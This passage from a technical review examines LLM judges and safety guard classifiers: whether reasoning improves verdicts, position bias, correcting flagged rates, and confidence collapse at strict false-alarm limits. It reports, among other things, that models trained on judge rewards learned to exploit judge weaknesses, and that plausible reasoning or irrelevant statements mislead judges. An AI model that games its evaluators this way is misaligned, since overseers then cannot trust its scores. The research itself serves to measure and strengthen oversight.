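Sol's gain came almost entirely from judging whether a step had completed a subgoal, where its F1 rose from 67.8 without reasoning to 94.3 at maximum effort. A reasoning trace should help with this question because the judge has to compare what the subgoal required with what had happened on the screen so far. Sol's F1 on feasibility fell from 67.5 to 61.9. More reasoning apparently made it more likely to overestimate the agent's chances of success. Human annotators called a subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases,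 while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort.

The bill rose by only a third because each task's prompt contained about 145,000 tokens, far more than any judge wrote. More reasoning can also replace a larger model. Terra at maximum effort slightly outscored Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less.

Reasoning helped judges of prose less in early tests. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores for news summaries and translations with human scores. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, with an average correlation of 0.35 against 0.40 on summaries. R1 did much better on one quality, consistency, which is whether the article supports the summary's claims (0.57 against 0.33). A judge can check consistency one claim at a time, so the result seems to fit the explanation.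 But OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did worse on consistency than GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason.

More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's grades for English–German translations, from a correlation of 0.47 to 0.58, but made no difference to its grades for summaries. The judge had to find and classify individual errors in the translations, whereas it had to score the summaries on each quality. However, Larionov and colleagues mostly compared separate models, such as R1 and V3, which differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.

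What a judge reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the original. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

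High reasoning effort raised one prompt's result from 0.546 to 0.669, but added only 0.013 to a better-designed prompt. The judges improved more when they listed the facts that the transcript establishes and then looked for each one in the note. With this procedure in a single prompt, a judge detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. Splitting the procedure into separate calls lowered these rates to 24.6% and 2.7%, so both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues explain that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to point to. A list gives the judge something to check, which an instruction to think harder doesn't do.

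Liu and colleagues found a similar result in a controlled comparison of Qwen3 judges as sources of training rewards. Models trained with reasoning judges scored higher than models trained with direct judges, according to the larger judge whose verdicts both kinds of judge had learned to imitate. The reasoning judges had this advantage only if they learned from the larger judge's reasoning traces as well as its verdicts, and reasoned at sufficient length. Some of the trained models also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges, so a high score in this experiment doesn't guarantee a better answer.

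### Safety labels with and without traces

Na's LeanGuard study tests whether a guard needs to reason. It uses GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples, each with safety labels and a written trace. Na trained one copy of a model to write the trace and then the labels, and another to write only the labels, with the same data, number of passes and other training settings. Na ran each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 13 public test sets, which cover harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. The scores are the mean F1 over those three tasks.

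| Model | Parameters | Trained with traces | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The Llama row is the most informative. Its difference of 0.07 is much smaller than the variation between seeds, which was up to 0.4. T5 lost 7 points with traces, but Na treats this as secondary evidence. During training, the model always continued from a correct trace, while in the test it had to continue from its own, and a small model's early mistakes can carry over into the verdict. The LeanGuard row shows that a small encoder can match a reasoning guard, but not that encoders are better in general, because ModernBERT is also a newer model.

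Na trained the Llama guards only briefly, with a method that adjusts a small share of the weights, so traces might help with more training. The published GuardReasoner-1B, which had a longer training procedure on the same examples, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, 0.63 points above the Llama guard trained briefly on labels alone.

*GuardReasoner* (2025) reports a far larger benefit. With traces, its guards scored 81.0, 81.9 and 83.3 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Baselines that learned only labels scored 74.7, 72.7 and 67.5. (The first of these figures doesn't match the baseline's three task scores, which average 72.3.)

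Oddly, the baseline gets worse as the model grows, mostly at detecting refusals. At 8 billion parameters, its F1 on refusals was 56.6, while a second baseline trained on only one of the source datasets reached 87.7. Neither baseline reasoned, so a lack of reasoning can't explain the difference. The more likely cause is the mixture of datasets, which don't all label the same things. Na's direct guard was trained on the labels in GuardReasoner's finished training set, where every example has all three, and the gap closed. GuardReasoner's comparison therefore probably overstates how much the reasoning traces helped.

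A third test comes from REALGUARD, the guard that replaces written reasoning with internal steps. Liu and colleagues continued training GuardReasoner's models in several ways from the same starting point. At 1 billion parameters, REALGUARD scored 1.19 points above the version trained only on labels and 0.65 above the one that kept its written traces, so written traces added about half a point over labels alone. However, all of these versions had learned from traces earlier, so the label-only one may have kept some of the benefit.

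The results differ slightly when images are involved. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, trained a 2-billion-parameter guard called ResponseGuard to label text and images without reasoning, and compared it with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard trained on the same examples. ResponseGuard scored slightly higher on harmful responses (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) but lower on harmful requests (75.9 against 78.7).

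On text-only requests, the gap was about one point, so most of the difference came from images. Na suggests that the image component of both guards is the weak point, and notes that the reasoning guard gave only about 6% of its attention to the image when it reached its verdict. However, the two guards come from different base models, so either the base model or the reasoning could account for the lead on requests.

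### Switching reasoning off or training without it

Other studies find that reasoning clearly improves safety verdicts. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, report higher accuracy with reasoning for most of their safety judges and for judges that detect made-up claims. The gain was as much as 11 points in models fine-tuned for the task. (At very low false-positive rates the order reversed, which is a matter of confidence more than accuracy.)

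The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a direct verdict can come from a model trained to answer directly, as Na's guard was, or from a model that normally reasons but has its reasoning switched off. Chegini and colleagues define their direct mode as using no reasoning during inference, when the model is in use. For models that normally reason, they inserted an empty thinking section so that the model went straight to the answer. The one fine-tuned safety guard they describe learned from GuardReasoner's examples with reasoning traces, and they appear to have switched its reasoning off in the same way.

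A guard trained to decide after a reasoning trace may do badly when it has to decide without one, as Chegini and colleagues' figures suggest. Compared with the base model, fine-tuning raised the guard's accuracy with reasoning by 2.9 points and lowered its accuracy without reasoning by 3.1. Six points of the difference between the two modes therefore arose during fine-tuning. Those points reflect what the guard was trained to do and are weak evidence about whether the task needs reasoning.

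Switching reasoning off is a fairer test when the model has been trained both with and without it. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained three guards from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the first only on labels and the second on labels with reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The third saw traces for half of its examples and only labels for the other half, with a marker in the prompt to select the mode. The table compares these guards with the other safety results, using F1 in every row except Qwen3's, which shows accuracy.

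| Judge and study | How the researchers removed reasoning | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Jayarao and colleagues) | Switched off in a model trained for both modes | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Llama 8B, dual-mode (Sreedhar and colleagues) | Switched off in a guard trained for both modes | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 8B, separate guards (Sreedhar and colleagues) | Trained without traces | 83.2 | 84.1 |
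| Llama 1B (Na) | Trained without traces | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| GuardReasoner 8B (*GuardReasoner*) | Trained without traces, on a different mix of labels | 67.5 | 83.3 |

Apart from GuardReasoner, only Qwen3, a general model not trained as a guard, gains much from reasoning. For the other guards, which were trained on the labels, writing a reasoning trace adds at most one point.

With reasoning off, Sreedhar and colleagues' dual-mode guard scored 1.5 points higher than the guard trained without reasoning traces. Training on traces may therefore help even if the guard never writes any. This would also help to explain why guards with internal reasoning can match or beat their teachers. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), such a guard outscored its teacher, which writes out its reasoning, in six of nine comparisons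 on harmful prompts.

When Sreedhar and colleagues shortened the training traces from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, the F1 score on standard safety tests stayed at 84.1. But a judge of mathematics would struggle to fit the necessary working into one sentence.

A guard model also needs training to use its reasoning. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can give its label before or after an explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning, explaining first didn't reliably help and sometimes seemed to lead to the wrong label. Explanations began to support the verdict only after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels.

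### Do safety labels need reasoning, or are the tests too easy?

Na offers two explanations for the LeanGuard result. Moderation may not need intermediate steps, or the current tests may be too easy to reward them. Several of Na's results show that the tests are not very demanding. LeanGuard reached 81.4 with a quarter of the training data, and 80.6 after Na corrupted 30% of its training labels. Na also reduced the encoder's many internal numbers to a single one. Ranking items by that number placed a random harmful item above a random harmless one about 93% of the time.

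But guards' scores have levelled off at around 82, when they should be close to 100 if the tests were merely easy. Wrong labels may account for part of the remaining gap, and better reasoning would not close that part. For *GuardReasoner*, three annotators re-examined items on which the guard disagreed with the official label, and judged some of those labels to be mistaken. Correcting the labels on one test set, ToxicChat, raised GPT-4o's F1 from 73.4 to 77.9. However, the annotators had read the guard's explanations, which may have swayed them.

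A better test is to give the guard a written policy that contradicts what it learned, such as one that allows slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. Sreedhar and colleagues tested guards on two collections with such policies. On CoSA, where the policies depend on the setting, the guard trained with full reasoning traces scored 88.2, the one trained with one-sentence traces scored 83.7, and the one trained only on labels scored 81.8. On DynaGuardrail, whose rules include bans on financial and tax advice, full traces scored 87.6 and labels alone 87.1. The base model and training examples were the same, so the 6-point gain from full traces on CoSA is good evidence that reasoning can help with safety verdicts when the guard has to work out how an unfamiliar rule applies.

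*LPG* (2026) reports an even larger effect for a model not trained as a guard. Given a full list of policies, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9 without thinking and 55.1 with it. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, scored 56.6. The researchers then deleted only the rule that an unsafe item had broken, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3 changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases without thinking and 82% with it, while DynaGuard did so in 36%. DynaGuard had evidently learned what policies tend to forbid and often failed to apply the policy it was given.

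This evidence favours the view that standard safety tests don't require the steps that some real policies do. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), however, is a clear counterexample. It covers guards that apply changing policies to images, and thinking consistently lowered their scores. The best results came from training on matched pairs, where one policy allows an image and another forbids it. A guard can apparently learn to apply a policy directly if its training shows where the rules differ. If so, reasoning is most useful for rules the guard wasn't trained on.

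The form of the reasoning also matters for guard models. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard given ordinary training on reasoning traces did slightly worse than one without reasoning, while a guard trained to consider two competing hypotheses beat both. Similarly, with clinical notes, a specific procedure helped more than extra effort did.

All the guards that researchers trained both with and without traces have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The GPT-5.6 results show that much larger judges can still gain from reasoning when the candidates are long and complicated. It is still unclear whether a guard of that size would gain anything from reasoning when it assigns ordinary safety labels.

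## How consistent are a judge's verdicts, and how should its errors be reported?

A judge that always picks the longer of two answers gives the same verdict every time, whichever answer comes first. If experts prefer the longer answer in only half of the pairs, this judge agrees with them half the time, which is no better than chance. Running it twice on the same pair would not reveal the problem.

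"Consistent" can mean that a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt, keeps its verdict when irrelevant details change, or agrees with qualified people. The first two are easy to test because the researcher doesn't need to know which answer is better.

### Repeated prompts and reversed answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges without human labels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question, and it may call a tie.

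Feng and colleagues measured repeatability by having a judge compare each of 800 pairs of answers 20 times. They estimated that a verdict has at least a 97% chance of matching the judge's usual verdict for that pair. Reversing the order of the answers changed far more verdicts than repeating the comparison did.

| Judge | Easy pairs with inconsistent verdicts (%) | Hard pairs with inconsistent verdicts (%) |
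|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5 | 33.2 |

If each verdict strays from the usual one 3% of the time, two verdicts on the same pair will disagree by chance at most about 6% of the time. Most of the inconsistency on hard pairs must therefore come from the order in which the answers are shown. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5 fails in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its detailed results give 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.) An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, was inconsistent on 81.5% of hard pairs. Picking at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would make it inconsistent on 67%, so this model often chose by position.

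The human figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as position bias, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people.

SAGE's other measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking. No ranking fits the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.1 changes per hard question. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change, and Gemini had 3.75 such pairs per question (25% of 15), so circular preferences added little to the effect of order. They added more among people, who needed 6.5 changes and had 5.0 inconsistent pairs.

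Feng and colleagues suggest using these measures as a stand-in for accuracy when there are no labels. Across 13 models, the ranking by inconsistency had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by error rate on RewardBench 2. The measures are useful for choosing among judges of very different ability, but they don't prove that a particular judge is accurate, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both.

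Verdicts also depend on whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them directly. Feng and colleagues checked how often the answer with the higher separate score also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, this happened in 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones, although tied scores may account for some of the mismatches.

### Does reasoning make verdicts more stable?

In the main SAGE runs, judges wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. On easy pairs, most judges became less consistent. On hard pairs, the effect varied by judge. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed about the same or fell slightly.

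Training a judge to reason had mixed results too. The 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLRM was inconsistent on 21% fewer hard pairs than the model it was built on, but the 3-billion-parameter version was inconsistent on 10% more.

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compares judges' grades for competition mathematics with human grades. Free-form reasoning often made the grades less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with people. Reasoning in a prescribed structure restored that agreement and often raised it above that of judges that didn't reason, especially with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The most reliable method was a single prompt in which the judge compared the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the best three methods for all five models tested.

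The two studies measure different things. SAGE counts how often a judge's choice between two answers changes when their order is swapped, and reasoning can make a judge rely less on position. A judge that grades one solution at a time has no order effect to reduce. Its free-form reasoning may instead focus on a different flaw each time, or penalise the same flaw more heavily in some traces than in others, which would make the grades vary more.

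The studies agree that fixed criteria help. In one SAGE experiment, the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16%. Feng and colleagues conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges apply different criteria to different pairs. Prescribing a structure for the judge's reasoning may help with mathematics for the same reason.

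### When the judge sees the candidate's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show this reasoning to the judge along with the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether this helps. The judge was given a question with either the answer alone or the answer and the reasoning, and had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. These were direct verdicts, so the only reasoning involved was the answering model's.

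The table shows results for 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

| Author of the answers (share correct) | Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Verdicts that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (35.6%) | Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 93.6 | 54.6 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 75.8 → 84.0 |
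| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 → 69.8 | 90.0 → 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4%) | GPT-4o | 52.8 → 91.6 | 88.0 → 51.6 |

In the first row, the small judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 91% with it. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 64.4% of the time, more often than Qwen3-8B was in either condition.

Qwen3-8B's reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject many more wrong answers, though the judge also rejected more correct ones. With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, its accuracy fell by 34 points, so even a strong judge can be misled. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

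The same leniency can look like an improvement on easy mathematics, because when almost every answer is correct, a judge that accepts everything scores about as well as a good one. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to grade-school problems, 94% of which were correct, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, with the judge accepting 99% of the answers. On 140 harder problems, half of which it had answered correctly, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

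Irrelevant details in the reasoning also affected judges' verdicts. Tu and colleagues left the answers unchanged but added four true, irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

Authorship made little difference in this study. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge that could see the reasoning. However, Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The results may differ because short factual answers leave little room for a preference in style or approach.

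Tu and colleagues tested only direct verdicts, so it is unclear whether judges that reason first would be harder to mislead. In the Qwen3 study, thinking did reduce the effects of order and length.

### When experts disagree

Even qualified people agree only part of the time on some judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten recruited researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

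At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time when the researcher providing the label was strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps only confident verdicts in which the two scores differ by at least 2 points, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that humans agree with its labels 77% of the time.

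That estimate is indirect, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the label's author, then checked which proposal had the higher score. This gave a result for 85 pairs, excluding ties. Using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers just 50 pairs.

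The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The others scored from about 41% upwards, almost all within the range expected from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so general progress in models since August had not improved this kind of judgement.

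Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the final figures average over both orders.

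Some of the errors occurred because models focused on how well each proposal answered its prompt, which the instructions told them not to do. They did this when both proposals answered the same prompt, and hiding the prompt raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18, far below chance.

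A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that in *TASTE*, people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores, so 77% is the level of agreement under these conditions, not a fixed upper limit.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Developers often report the share of responses that a judge flags as if it were the share that is actually bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct this figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

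A judge's flags include the bad items that it catches and the acceptable items that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

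Suppose a guard flags 12% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of unsafe responses is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 82 are unsafe, and the guard flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 safe ones, for a total of 120 flagged responses.

With these error rates, the flagged rate is higher than the true unsafe rate when fewer than a third of the responses are unsafe, and lower when more than a third are. At exactly a third, the missed responses and the false alarms cancel out.

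The correction's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When the judge is poor, dividing by J magnifies every error in the other numbers.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, and these estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

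variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where F is the flagged rate, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The guard has judged n responses, and people have labelled m₀ acceptable and m₁ unsafe ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of T. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples, which the figures below leave out.)

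Suppose the guard in the example has judged 10,000 responses.

| Source of the estimate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Guard, with its error rates known exactly | 7.5% to 9.0% |
| Guard, with error rates from 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable responses | 3.5% to 12.9% |
| Guard, with error rates from 20 unsafe and 180 acceptable responses | 4.5% to 12.0% |
| No guard, 200 random responses labelled by people | 4.4% to 12.0% |

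An interval that ignores the uncertainty in the error rates is far too narrow, about a sixth of the proper width when labels are split equally between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Judging more responses would hardly narrow the proper interval, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Most responses are acceptable, so a small error in that estimate greatly changes the estimated number of false alarms. It is therefore better to use most of the labels on acceptable responses. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, evaluators label a small pilot set first and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

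The last row shows that counting the unsafe responses among 200 random ones gives almost the same precision as the guard's 10,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini would have on an easier benchmark. A judge saves more labelling if the developer can measure its error rates once and reuse them for later batches or other models, but that requires the error rates to stay the same.

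### When the error rates come from different data

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad items differs between the labelled data and the new data. Sensitivity is measured only on bad items and specificity only on acceptable ones, so changing the share of bad items affects neither measure. The correction does require the judge to be as accurate on each kind of item as it was in the labelled data.

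That can easily fail if the new responses are harder to judge. Suppose the guard's specificity is 0.95 on the labelled data but only 0.90 on the new data. If the guard still flags 12% of responses, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%, but the developer reports 8.2%. The flagged rate would suggest a mistake only if it fell below 5%, because the formula would then give a negative rate.

Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. According to the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate, and the correction with shared error rates widened this gap to 33.0 points. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the gap was also in the wrong direction, and the correction widened it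 from 11.5 to 21.8 points. The intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so each result looked conclusive.

The errors are larger because the correction divides the raw gap between two models by J when it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so a raw gap of −12.7 became about −33. But its J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, which means it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones, so the assumption of shared error rates was badly wrong.

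Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but with Mistral Large the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ did better: its estimate of +14.9 points was too high but in the right direction. This method starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts, which get less weight when the judge is poor.

PPI++ has its own weakness. Lee and colleagues show that it and related methods become biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled data and the new data. The Rogan–Gladen formula can handle that difference. Labelling a random sample of the responses under evaluation, separately for each model, protects against both problems, but it requires most of the labelling that reusing old labels would avoid.

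Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its rates are raw or corrected, how many labelled items the correction uses, and whether the compared models share them. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals and, when comparing models, the difference in J between them. A large difference is a strong reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small difference doesn't make it safe to do so. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were within the margin of error, yet the correction with shared error rates showed a clear gap between them.

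All of these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. For a task like judging research proposals, a report should also include how often qualified people agree with each other, because a judge with a measured sensitivity of 0.77 may be doing as well as another expert would.

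## What does reasoning do to the confidence behind a verdict?

A reasoned verdict usually has a token probability close to 0 or 1, even when the judge could easily have decided the other way. On many tasks it is right more often than a direct verdict, but its probability is a poorer guide to how doubtful the case was. This matters a great deal for a guard that may block no more than 1% of harmless traffic, but hardly at all when a developer only wants to know which of two answers is better.

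Suppose a guard reads a borderline response, and that 60% of the traces it might write argue that the response is unsafe and 40% that it is safe. Once a trace has concluded that the response helps with a crime, the verdict "unsafe" follows with a probability of perhaps 0.99. After a trace with the opposite conclusion, that probability is 0.01. The overall probability of "unsafe" is the average over all possible traces:

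P(unsafe) = 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

A developer who runs the guard once sees only 0.99 or 0.01, never the 0.60. The uncertainty is now in which reasoning trace the guard writes. A direct verdict has no trace, so any uncertainty has to show in the probability of the verdict token.

Training probably strengthens the effect. Na notes that GuardReasoner learned first from reasoning traces that support the correct label, then in a second stage that favoured traces leading to that label. A guard trained this way sees hardly any examples in which the argument supports the wrong verdict, so it learns to treat the argument as decisive.

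In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) measured how closely a judge's score follows its trace. They trained a small judge on about 100,000 texts that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5 with written reasons. When the judge scored the same texts using GPT-4's traces, its typical error was 0.12 points. When it used traces it had written itself, the error was 0.63. Only the trace had changed, but the judge may have remembered some of GPT-4's traces and their scores.

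### Less for the average to work with

In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared taking a judge's most likely score with taking the mean of its possible scores, weighted by probability. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When they used the mean, direct verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones in 30 of the 40 cases in which the judge scored answers one at a time or compared two answers.

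Wang and colleagues attribute this to the narrowing of the distribution. After a reasoning trace, the less likely scores seldom keep enough probability to move the mean much. Suppose a direct judge puts 60% of the probability on a score of 3 for each of two answers, and the other 40% on 4 for the first answer and on 2 for the second. The means are 3.4 and 2.6. If a trace raises the probability of a 3 to 99% in both cases and leaves 1% on the other score, the means are 3.01 and 2.99. That difference can easily disappear, because another trace might have led to a 4 and moved the mean by about a point.

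Small models choosing between two answers were a clear exception and got much worse without reasoning. Developers often train small judges to write feedback before a verdict, so these models may never have learned to give one without it, like the guards trained on traces.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues used only one prompt per setting and didn't test whether averaging several reasoned scores would recover the lost detail.

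TRACT shows that training can preserve some of that detail. Ordinary training treats the scores as unrelated labels. If the true score is 1 and the judge puts 20% of the probability elsewhere, the penalty is the same whether that 20% is on 2 or on 5. Chiang and colleagues added a penalty for the squared distance between the judge's probability-weighted mean score and the true score. Moving the 20% from 2 to 5 raises the mean from 1.2 to 1.8 and this added penalty from 0.04 to 0.64.

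The table shows the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets, for judges built on Mistral-7B.

| Training | Direct | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reading the most likely score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| With the squared-distance penalty, reading the mean | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped in both rows, but less than half as much in the second. The direct judge with the new penalty also beat the reasoning judge with ordinary training, so a developer who changes only the reasoning may miss a larger gain from changing how the judge is trained and how it reports its scores.

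The mean of the judge's score distribution can still be useful after a trace. In one variant, Chiang and colleagues trained the judge in the ordinary way on traces that an earlier version had written. Using the mean instead of the printed score raised the judge's correlation from 0.521 to 0.617. Each training example paired a trace with the true score, even when the trace had led to a different one. The judge could therefore learn that traces like its own sometimes lead to the wrong score, which probably kept its distribution from narrowing completely.

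### When only a few false alarms are allowed

The loss of detail is most serious for a guard with a strict limit on false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe items, a maximum false-positive rate of 1% allows 10 false alarms. A reasoning judge gives 80 unsafe and 15 safe items the same score of 0.99, and everything else a low score. No threshold can separate those 95 items, and flagging them all would cause 15 false alarms, so the judge can't catch any unsafe items within the limit. A direct judge makes more mistakes overall, but it can catch 45 unsafe items with only 10 false alarms.

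| Judge and threshold | Unsafe items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, just below 0.99 | 80 | 15 |
| Reasoning, above 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, at the tenth false alarm | 45 | 10 |

Any threshold that flags the reasoning judge's 80 unsafe items also flags 15 safe ones, which exceeds the limit. The direct judge can catch 45 unsafe items without exceeding it. If the limit were 2%, or 20 false alarms, the reasoning judge would catch all 80 and would probably be the better choice.

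The developer could also flag two thirds of the tied items at random. On average, this would catch 53 unsafe items, more than the direct judge catches, with 10 false alarms. But it works only because the reasoning judge is already close to the limit on false alarms. If 150 safe items had scored 0.99, the developer could flag only one tied item in 15 and would catch about 5 unsafe ones.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either, because any adjustment that preserves their order leaves the same safe items above the same unsafe ones. Breaking ties caused by rounding may help a little. A score rounds to 1.000 whether the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is 8 or 12, so a developer should rank items by the gap itself. This improves recall only if the unsafe items tend to have larger gaps than the safe items they were tied with.

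### Better accuracy and worse recall

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested this trade-off on two yes/no tasks. In the first, the judge decided whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response was safe, using nine datasets. In the second, it decided whether an answer was supported by a given text or contained made-up claims, using six datasets.

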